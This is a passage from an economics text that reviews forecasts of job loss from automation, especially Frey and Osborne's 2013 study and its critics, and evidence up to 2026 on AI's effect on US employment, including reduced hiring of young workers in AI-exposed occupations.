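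The basic version of the model reaches this result by holding each firm's output fixed, which rules out the sales growth that saved the weavers' jobs. It also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when owners spend some of their profits there. It gets worse when AI raises output, because each firm then also automates to win sales from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when all the firms do the same. Better AI therefore does more harm in this model, the opposite of Jones's conclusion. The model covers a single industry, however, and money that people stop spending there can support jobs in another. Governments and central banks can also try to restore spending, as they do in recessions. The mechanism is most plausible if many industries cut staff at once, and nobody has measured how large its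 effect would be.

### When no task is left for people

The elasticity rule no longer applies once machines do the whole job. With an elasticity of 1.5 and machines that cost nothing, automating half of a job's work raises employment by 41 per cent, and automating 90 per cent more than triples it. Automating the remaining 10 per cent reduces employment to zero, because machines do all the work no matter how much more customers buy. Rising employment in a partly automated occupation, like rising pay, is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the last task is automated.

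In the past this rarely mattered. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. In 2019 he expected AI to keep automating occupations only partially for the next ten or twenty years, with some drivers and warehouse workers as possible exceptions. He did not mention telephone agents, though AI systems can now do most of their tasks.

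## Forecasts of mass job loss from 2013 to 2019 and what happened

Bessen found that automation had hardly ever eliminated a whole occupation. The best-known study of the 2010s covered 702 occupations and estimated that machines might soon be able to do all the work in occupations employing almost half of American workers. According to the New Statesman, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers adopted its method, and a designer of Finland's universal basic income experiment cited it. Enough time has passed to test parts of the study against employment data.

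### From 70 occupations to 47 per cent

Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, accepted the routine-task model as an account of the past, but in *The Future of Employment* (2013) they dropped its assumption that computers can only follow explicit rules. They argued that machines could already do almost any task for which enough data existed, unless it involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks". They measured each bottleneck with ratings from the O\*NET catalogue.

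| Bottleneck | What is hard for machines | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception and manipulation | Handling irregular objects in cluttered places | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Having ideas that are both new and valuable | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Reading and responding to people | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

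Most of the ratings describe the level of skill a job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates at speed a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery a high level.

At a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers scored 70 occupations. They read each job description and gave the occupation a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do every task in it, assuming plenty of data was available, and a 0 otherwise. They chose only occupations they felt sure about. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) counted 37 ones, including cashiers, accountants, taxi drivers and dishwashers, and 33 zeros, including surgeons, clergy, plumbers and economists.

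Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict the label from the nine ratings. The model gives similar answers for occupations with similar ratings. It places each occupation on a scale, f, and converts f into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Together, these occupations covered 97 per cent of US jobs in 2010. The model gave each occupation a score and converted it to a probability, so that a score of 0 became 0.5, 0.85 became 0.70 and 3 became 0.95. The paper called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. High-risk occupations had 47 per cent of the jobs, medium-risk ones 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent.

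The high-risk group included most transport, logistics, office support and factory workers, and many people in sales and services. Low-paid occupations tended to have higher risk scores than well-paid ones, a change from previous decades, when computers had mostly replaced workers in the middle of the pay scale.

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They deliberately left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance, growth in demand, and the possibility that automating some tasks would free workers to do others. These factors include nearly all the reasons economists had for expecting slow replacement.

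### What a score means

A score of 0.9 means that an occupation's nine ratings are similar to those of the occupations the Oxford group labelled automatable. It does not mean that machines can do 90 per cent of the job, or that the job has a 90 per cent chance of disappearing by some date. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled occupations gets a score near 0.5 because Frey and Osborne built the model that way.

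To check the model, they hid half of the 70 labels, predicted them from the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model scored the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the group labelled occupations consistently, but it cannot show that the labels were right.

The model's scores sometimes contradicted the group's labels. The group had labelled surveyors automatable and economists safe, but surveyors scored only 0.38 and economists 0.43. In *Automation and the future of work*, a later defence of the study, Osborne and Frey (2018) were pleased that the model had classed waiters as automatable against the experts' opinion, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is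 very little evidence about how many will.

Coelli and Borland doubted the labels. The official task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing staff, advising managers and designing control systems, and they could not see how the group had agreed that machines could do all these tasks. The group had also assumed that the data would be available, although collecting information is an important part of many professional jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations the group labelled automatable, 12 had average or above-average ratings for getting information.

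Frey and Osborne argued that dexterity protects jobs, but across their full list, occupations that need more dexterity scored higher for automation. Coelli and Borland tried simpler models and still found no sign that dexterity lowered the scores, so they thought the hand-labelling was the likely cause. The group that did the labelling had marked several manual jobs as automatable, including sewing machine operators, fast-food cooks and dishwashers.

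Coelli and Borland also recalculated the headline figure with different cut-offs. Their figure at a cut-off of 0.7 differs slightly from the original because they left out the self-employed.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US jobs |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Nothing in the method favours a cutoff of 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.8. A newspaper could have reported 31 or 64 per cent from the same scores, and the public debate would probably have gone differently.

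### How the same labels gave 9 per cent

The best-known rival estimate came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), three economists in Mannheim. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they objected that machines automate tasks, and that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeepers a score of 0.98, but only 24 per cent of American bookkeepers do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For shop salespeople, who scored 0.92, the share was 4 per cent.

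Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which individual workers report what they do at work. The survey records occupations only in broad groups, so each American worker could belong to several of the 702 occupations. They gave workers the scores of all the occupations they might belong to and estimated how the scores related to each worker's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the scores that fitted best, and repeated the procedure until the weights settled. They applied the resulting formula to workers in 20 other countries. They estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries, with national figures ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

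Osborne and Frey replied that Arntz and colleagues' formula included sex, education and income, so it would make a female taxi driver with a doctorate seem safer from a driverless car than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. The formula did include these characteristics, although most of its variables describe tasks.

Coelli and Borland instead attributed the low figure mostly to the survey's broad occupational groups, and much less to real differences between people in the same occupation. Suppose a group consists of two occupations of equal size, one scoring 0.95 and the other 0.15, and the survey's questions do not distinguish between their workers. A formula based on the survey would give everyone about 0.55. The share of workers above 0.7 would drop from half to zero, although nobody's job had changed.

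The size of the disagreement also depends on the cut-off for high risk. A 2018 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, used the same labels and found 14 per cent of jobs at high risk across member countries, and about 10 per cent in the United States. But Frey and Osborne pointed out that another 32 per cent of jobs in that study scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise the OECD's share from 14 to 46 per cent and Frey and Osborne's from 47 to 64 per cent, narrowing the gap from 33 percentage points to 18.

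The estimates of 47, 9 and 10 per cent for the United States all depend on the opinions that one group of researchers gave in 2013 about 70 occupations. If those opinions were wrong, a better statistical method could not correct the error.

Arntz and colleagues were right that face-to-face work makes full automation harder. But that work protects a worker only if the employer cannot move it to someone else. A firm with ten bookkeepers who each spend an hour a day with clients could give all the meetings to two of them. Osborne and Frey made a similar point about farming. Labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

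### Forecasts with a date

Few of the best-known estimates gave a date by which jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne quoted a 2013 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that advanced algorithms could substitute for about 140 million knowledge workers worldwide. A later McKinsey study, according to the New Statesman, put about a third of roles in rich countries such as the United States and Germany at risk. Other researchers applied Frey and Osborne's scores to their own countries and got figures such as 35 per cent for Finland and 59 per cent for Germany. As quoted, all of these are estimates of technical potential.

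In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that could supposedly make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself in less than a year. According to the 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article on automation, this and similar machines led some people to suggest that fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 per cent by about 2030. Employment in the industry rose by 30 per cent between 2008 and 2018, to almost 4.2 million.

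The article covers 27 occupations described as endangered in widely read works on automation. Together they employed 31 million people in 2008, about a fifth of the workforce. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2018 with what happened and includes Frey and Osborne's ratings where available.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's rating | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
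| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telemarketers | High | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Cashiers | High | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Shop salespeople | High | +8.3% | +0.5% |
| Paralegals | High | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Customer service representatives | Medium (0.55) | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Computer programmers | Medium (0.48) | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | Medium (0.38) | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Reporters and news analysts | Low (0.07–0.11) | −6.3% | −28.3% |
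| Lawyers | Low (0.035) | +13.0% | +8.5% |
| All 27 occupations | | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US occupations | | +10.1% | +6.6% |

As a group, the at-risk occupations grew slightly faster than average. The Bureau's projection for the group was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. For example, the Bureau correctly projected that employment would fall for programmers and rise for translators, but it greatly underestimated both changes.

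The two steepest falls in the table are also poor evidence of automation. The Bureau attributes the loss of telemarketing jobs mostly to caller ID and official "do not call" lists, and the fall in programming jobs mostly to work moving abroad. Employment also shifted from programming to a neighbouring occupation, as the number of programmers fell by about 176,000 while the number of software engineers who develop applications rose by 429,000. Reporters lost jobs because the internet took readers and advertising from newspapers.

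Employment grew faster in the occupations where new robots and AI were the main threat than in the others, the opposite of what would be expected if those technologies had been destroying jobs. The Bureau put ten of the occupations in that category, including cleaners, warehouse labourers and translators, and their combined employment grew by 13.9 per cent. Employment in the other 17, which older software and the internet had also affected, grew by only 2.7 per cent.

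However, the comparison starts five years before Frey and Osborne published their study, and many of the new technologies were barely in commercial use by 2018. It strongly suggests that these occupations were not already collapsing, but it is weak evidence about what would happen once the machines worked well.

### The scores against employment, 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's full set of scores with the change in employment in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. They tested only whether occupations with higher scores had grown more slowly, not whether 47 per cent of jobs had vanished, because Frey and Osborne had not forecast that.

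High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent and the others by 10.9 per cent. This gap could easily be chance, because growth varied widely between occupations. The exact scores predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk label did. An occupation with a score of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a score of 0, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

But this result came mostly from office and sales jobs, which were already classed as vulnerable in the routine-task model. Routine office and sales occupations grew by about 1 per cent over the five years, while routine manual work, nonroutine manual work, and professional and managerial work each grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 per cent of the routine office and sales jobs in the high-risk group. When Coelli and Borland controlled for these four types of work, the difference linked to the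 scores fell to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Someone using the 2003 theory could have predicted the changes equally well without the scores. But the four types of work explained only about 8 per cent of the differences in growth between occupations, and the scores alone explained about 2 per cent.

The clearest failed forecast was for personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home. Frey and Osborne rated the occupation at high risk of automation, but its employment rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

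Frey and Osborne's theory that dexterity protects workers may have been better than their scores. Employment grew 6.3 points more slowly in the third of jobs that need the least dexterity and awkward movement than in the middle third, which fits the theory. But the jobs that need the most dexterity grew no faster than the middle third, so the support is weak.

*Oops*, a 2022 article by the Washington think tank ITIF, extended a simpler comparison to the end of 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, whom Frey and Osborne considered almost certain to be automatable, had risen by 16.4 per cent since 2013. Employment of recreational therapists, whom they rated the least automatable, had fallen by 8.9 per cent. Occupations with higher automation scores tended to have weaker job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores explained about 7 per cent of the differences in growth.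 The article's title refers to a "predicted 47 percent of job loss", a prediction that Frey and Osborne had not made.

### Counts up to 2024

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since published counts for 2024 and new projections for 2034. The next table gives the figures, in thousands of jobs, for three occupations that work mainly with language. The last column shows the 2029 figures that the Bureau had projected from 2019.

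| Occupation | 2008 | 2019 | 2024 | 2029, as projected from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service representatives | 2,252 | 3,019 | 2,814 | 2,960 |
| Interpreters and translators | 51 | 77 | 75 | 93 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 302 | 338 | 376 | 373 |
| All US occupations | 150,930 | 162,797 | 169,956 | 168,835 |

Total employment passed the level that the Bureau had projected for 2029 five years early, despite the pandemic. Paralegal employment also passed its projected level, although Frey and Osborne had rated the occupation high risk. Customer service employment had grown by a third in the eleven years to 2019, but by 2024 it had fallen by about 205,000 jobs and was well below the level projected for 2029. The number of translators had stopped growing, although the Bureau had projected 20 per cent growth over the decade.

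The Bureau now says that AI has made translators more productive and reduced demand for them. It also expects AI to limit demand for customer service staff and paralegals. But these figures do not show how much of the change since 2019 was due to AI. The pandemic and the release of ChatGPT both occurred in the five years between the two counts, and employers had been moving call-centre work abroad for many years.

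Frey and Osborne gave customer service representatives and translators a medium risk of automation. They expected the automation of medium-risk work to depend mainly on progress in machine dexterity, which matters for repair work but hardly for answering telephones or translating documents.

### Jobs that did disappear

The most dramatic forecasts failed, but machines may still have displaced some workers. Several clerical occupations on the Oxford group's list of automatable work have shrunk sharply. The United States had about 83,000 credit authorisers, checkers and clerks in 1999, 30,000 in 2018 and 12,000 in 2024. Over the same years, the number of medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings, fell from 97,000 to 54,000 and then 44,000, and the Bureau expects speech recognition to reduce it further. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of file clerks fell by 59 per cent and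 the number of switchboard operators by 71 per cent.

These workers did routine office tasks, and most of the job losses came from older technology, such as databases, scanners and automatic telephone systems. Their occupations were already shrinking in 1999. Frey and Osborne's labels were correct for these occupations, but the routine-task model also predicted their decline.

Factory work declined as well. Between 1999 and 2018 the number of people who set up and operated drilling and boring machines fell by 85 per cent, and the number who set up and operated lathes fell by 65 per cent. Imports contributed to these losses, and the counts alone do not show how much was due to trade and how much to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data, which show displacement speeding up in manufacturing over the same decades, suggest that automation was an important cause.

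Welding was one of the first uses of industrial robots and remains one of the most common. The number of US welders fell by 17 per cent between 1999 and 2009, but by only 1 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Many welders evidently lost their jobs in the earlier decade, but robots did not go on to replace the rest. The remaining welders may have been doing the irregular work that robots do badly, although the counts do not show this.

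The Bureau's article also lists the occupations that lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs between 1999 and 2018, whatever the cause. These roughly 80 occupations together lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999. Rapid decline has therefore occurred, but only in a small part of the workforce. If 47 per cent of American jobs had disappeared over a similar period, the losses would have been about twelve times as large.

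### Was it a prediction?

Osborne and Frey wrote in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that it "said nothing about the pace" of automation. They compared the United States of 2013 with that of 1900, when more than 40 per cent of the workforce was in agriculture. A researcher in 1900 who estimated the share of jobs that new machines could take over might have reached a figure similar to theirs. The farm jobs did disappear, but over most of a century and without permanent mass unemployment.

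The defence is right about the 47 per cent but less convincing about the rest of the study. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that readers could treat the probability scale as a rough timeline, and that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also described two waves of automation separated by a plateau. Coelli and Borland thought the plateau was produced by the method, because a model of this kind, trained on an almost even split of ones and zeros, tends to push scores towards both ends. About seven years after the study appeared, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", but insisted that a job at risk of automation is not necessarily one that firms will automate.

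The order of the two waves now looks doubtful. Frey and Osborne expected transport, office and factory jobs to go first, and creative and socially demanding work to remain difficult for machines for a decade or two. They put the probability of automation at 0.038 for authors, 0.042 for application software developers, 0.047 for mathematicians and 0.082 for graphic designers. Within ten years AI could write fluent prose, computer code and images on request, and it has since become very good at mathematics. Dishwashers and fast-food cooks, whose jobs they had labelled automatable, still do work that robots handle slowly and unreliably. ITIF dismissed the hype about AI on the ground that a new image generator could make pictures but could not lay carpet. That example also counts against Frey and Osborne's ranking, because making pictures was the kind of work they had considered safe.

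Frey and Osborne predicted in their text that programs trained on large collections of code would eventually write software to a person's specification and do it better than human programmers. Their scores did not reflect this prediction, because the model used only the nine ratings, and software development rated high for originality.

Only tests of machines can refute the study's claim that machines could do all the work in 47 per cent of jobs. But employment data can refute the most alarming reading of the study, in which those jobs disappear steadily by 2033, the end of the "decade or two". High-risk occupations still had about 47 per cent of US jobs in 2018. If they had shrunk evenly from then towards zero in 2033, they would have lost about 30 million jobs by 2024. Total employment rose from 161 million to 170 million over those six years, so all the other occupations would have had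 to grow by almost half, which is not credible.

Large job losses could still come by 2033, after years of stable figures, if many jobs end only when machines take over the last task.

The predicted order of losses is easier to test. Between 2024 and 2034 the Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 762,000 jobs, or 3.9 per cent, and factory production to lose 1.1 per cent. It expects jobs in transport and moving materials to grow by 4.1 per cent. The Bureau assumes that technology will change jobs as gradually as it has in the past, and acknowledges that its methods are not designed for rapid change. If transport employment is falling by 2030, Frey and Osborne will have been right about the direction of change, and the Bureau will need to reconsider its assumption.

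## Employment since the release of ChatGPT

In November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the rate was 4.5 per cent a year earlier, and that the number of unemployed people had since fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20 per cent, or about 34 million people.

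### Why the totals are hard to read

The two figures come from different surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, and it asks households who is working and who is looking for work. Together, those two groups make up the labour force, which has about 172 million members, since the 6.9 million unemployed are 4.0 per cent of it. If the labour force grew by 0.5 per cent a year, employers would have to add about 69,000 jobs a month to keep the unemployment rate steady, and they would not have to add any if it did not grow.

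*Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists think this break-even number may now be close to zero. The population is ageing, and *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (Brookings, 2026) estimates that more people left the United States than moved there in 2025, and that the same will probably be true of 2026. Even so, *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (Wolfers, 2026) found only one earlier quarter since 2000 in which unemployment fell with such weak job growth.

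A single month's count is also unreliable. In early November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put October's gain at 165,000 jobs. A month later, the bureau lowered that figure by 21,000 and September's by 57,000, according to Gould's *A weakening labor market*. Job gains averaged 47,000 a month over the last three months.

Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks unemployment fell for the wrong reason, because people stopped looking for work. The share of the population with a job did not change. Slow wage growth also suggests that demand for workers is weak. If hiring were slow only because workers were scarce, firms should be raising wages to compete for them, but hourly earnings rose 3.0 per cent over the year while prices rose nearly 4 per cent.

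These totals rule out mass displacement so far, but a smaller effect might not show up in them. If AI eliminated 50,000 jobs a month while 50,000 workers a month retired or emigrated, unemployment would hardly change. Researchers therefore compare groups of workers, usually those in the occupations AI could affect most with those in the occupations it could affect least.

### The payroll study

The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and was revised a year later. The canaries are young workers, who may be the first to feel the effects of AI. The data come from ADP, which handles payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time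 workers. Following the same firms prevents new ADP customers from being counted as job growth. It also leaves out firms that closed, so employment in the sample grows faster than in the country as a whole.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured exposure in two ways. The first uses ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 of how much language models could help with each task in the O\*NET catalogue. The second uses Anthropic's records of which tasks people bring to its model Claude. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. The table gives the results for the first measure.

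| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

The headline figure of 19 per cent comes from the two rows that split young workers by exposure. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their employment had grown as fast as that of other young workers, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. The shortfall in the data for July 2025 was 15 per cent. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

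The loss barely shows up in total employment because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. If their employment had kept pace, total employment in the sample would be at most about 1.2 per cent higher.

Five other ways of ranking occupations by exposure to AI give similar results. Employment of young workers fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and rose in the least exposed occupations. The results are similar even though the rankings place some jobs differently. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high when exposure is measured by what AI could do and low when it is measured by how much people use it.

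Earlier versions of the study emphasised a different estimate, which compared exposed and less exposed jobs after allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring. In the first version, that estimate was a 13 per cent relative decline for young workers. The new version still finds declines with this method, but their size and precision vary with the sample, and the estimates changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern is due to AI.

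### Fewer hires, with no rise in departures

Employment in a group can shrink because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that more people were leaving. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at every age. Departures of young workers slowed at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs.

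A cut in hiring shrinks the youngest group of workers first. Suppose the electricity company has 100 call-centre workers aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age, and hires 25 people aged 22 every year to replace those who turn 26. If it starts hiring only 20 a year and dismisses nobody, the group falls to 80 after four years, while the number of older workers does not fall.

If the slowdown lasts, the gap should start to appear among workers in their late twenties as the smaller groups of recruits age. This may already be happening. In firms that the study follows from 2021, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 has grown 7 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the smaller set of firms followed from 2018, the difference is 5 points, which could be due to chance.

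A general hiring slowdown could produce a similar pattern without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze at all firms would hurt this age group most. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

### Automating and complementary use

Anthropic also sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this classification to compare occupations in which AI mostly replaces human effort with those in which it mostly assists. They estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in each kind of use, roughly the distance between an average occupation and a fairly high-scoring one.

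| Age | One step more automating use | One step more complementary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (could be chance) | +1.5% (borderline) |

This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved. Interest rates or remote work could reduce hiring in office jobs, but there is no obvious reason why they would do so mainly for the youngest workers and in jobs where people hand tasks to Claude. With newer records of Claude use, from September 2025 to April 2026, the effect of automating use on the youngest group is still −8.4 per cent.

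The evidence on complementary use is less clear. Some occupations score low on complementary use because hardly anyone in them uses Claude. With the newer records, the pattern across the five groups is mixed. The junior jobs in an occupation may also contain more of the simple tasks that people hand over to AI, and the data do not separate the tasks of junior and senior staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge they gain through practice. Young workers have mostly textbook knowledge. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that depend on written knowledge, but the pattern disappears after adjusting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on practical knowledge, and that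 result holds after the same adjustment.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young recruits are not clearly related to exposure to AI, and people who stayed in exposed jobs got slightly smaller pay rises at every age. The records cover only base pay, so they would not show a cut in bonuses or shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations. Employers also rarely cut salaries quickly, so a fall in demand for young workers could take years to affect their pay.

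### The gap in national surveys

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and people in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

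The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fell 7 points behind in the payroll data but pulled 25 points ahead in the survey.

Part of the difference may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration before publishing the 2024 figures, and it advises against comparing total numbers of workers across years. Counting each respondent equally, without the bureau's adjustments, raises the national gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still far below 13.2. The direction of the payroll result therefore looks fairly reliable, particularly for private office work, but 19 per cent is probably too high for the whole economy. Some of the missing young workers may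 have found jobs at new or small firms that ADP's sample does not cover.

### Studies that find little

Research on workers of all ages mostly finds no effect, which agrees with the totals in the payroll study. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. These figures leave out graduates who have never had a job, because statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job.

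The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found in October 2025 that employment in highly exposed occupations was fairly stable. Brookings reports in a review of the research that the mix of occupations in the US economy has changed over the past three years at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. The pace has not increased since ChatGPT's release. These studies would detect a large movement of workers out of exposed occupations, but they would show almost no change if employers hired fewer 22-year-olds and made up the difference with 40-year-olds.

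Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study (2025), as SIEPR describes it, links data on which workers use AI to data on their firms, rather than inferring use from a score for the whole occupation. AI changed what people did at work and how they divided their time, but it had no effect on their employment, hours or pay. This is good evidence that using AI did not quickly put these workers out of work. It provides little evidence about applicants whom firms decided not to hire, and models have improved greatly since 2025.

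American evidence on individual firms is similar. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found no sign that firms advertised fewer jobs after adopting AI. Economists at the payments company Ramp found that employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 per cent over the next two years, with most of the growth at the firms that spent most per employee. Growing firms can more easily afford new software, so this does not show that AI caused the growth. In Census Bureau data, only 5 per cent of firms report any effect of AI on their staff numbers, and as many report gains as losses.

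Comparisons over longer periods find similar results. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) ranked occupations by how well Microsoft's Copilot could help with their tasks. Occupations with high scores gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. Occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or medium risk in 2013 did worse than low-risk ones, although pay rose in all three groups. More than half of the period came before ChatGPT, so the study mainly shows that exposed occupations were doing well when the new models arrived.

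### Other evidence on young workers' hiring

Several studies with different data support the finding about young workers. Lee Tucker (2026) of the Census Bureau used records that employers must file with the government, which cover far more firms than ADP's data. The records show age and industry but not occupation. Tucker found that hiring of young people fell in industries with high exposure to AI, the same pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. This is probably the most useful check on the payroll study because the data do not come from one company's customers. However, industry is a crude measure of exposure, since a bank, for example, employs both analysts and security guards.

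Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used American résumés and job advertisements and also found less hiring into junior jobs. Klein Teeselink (2025) reports similar effects on young workers in the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR. In these studies the decline begins in 2022, which weakens the case that AI caused it, because the models of that year could do little office work.

The unemployment rate among recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. But online job advertisements for software developers have grown faster over the past year than those for other occupations. The two facts are compatible if firms are hiring experienced developers and few beginners. That would fit the payroll data, in which the decline among young workers includes software development.

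### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies job advertisements and careers, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Extending that trend to 2026 gives about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million. The report attributes the gap to workers "not being hired in the first place".

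White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the 1.5 million shortfall is jobs that were never created. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on the line used for comparison, and the next table shows how it changes with other reasonable choices.

| What white-collar employment should have done | Missing jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Followed its 2005–19 growth path | 1.5 million |
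| Stayed at its April 2023 level | 0.7 million |
| Grown as fast as the rest of the economy since April 2023 | About 1.8 million |
| Grown two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than its old path since 2019 | None |

The third row uses the 4.4 million jobs that the rest of the economy has added since April 2023, a rise of roughly 3.4 per cent. That starting date makes white-collar work look weak because firms had just finished an unusual burst of hiring. The trend line is based on years that include the recession of 2008 and 2009. A line based only on the recovery that followed would probably be steeper and leave a larger gap.

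There is also a case for a flatter trend line, because the labour force has hardly grown since early 2025 and, without new workers, not every occupation can keep growing at its earlier rate. If the trend rises by 1 per cent a year, holding it flat for two years would reduce the estimated shortfall by about 650,000 jobs. But a shortage of workers would not explain why white-collar jobs fell while other jobs increased. Something else has reduced white-collar employment relative to other employment, though by how much is far less certain.

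According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. Its evidence on entry-level work is more specific to AI, but the effect is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, but almost unchanged in the broader economy.

### Interest rates

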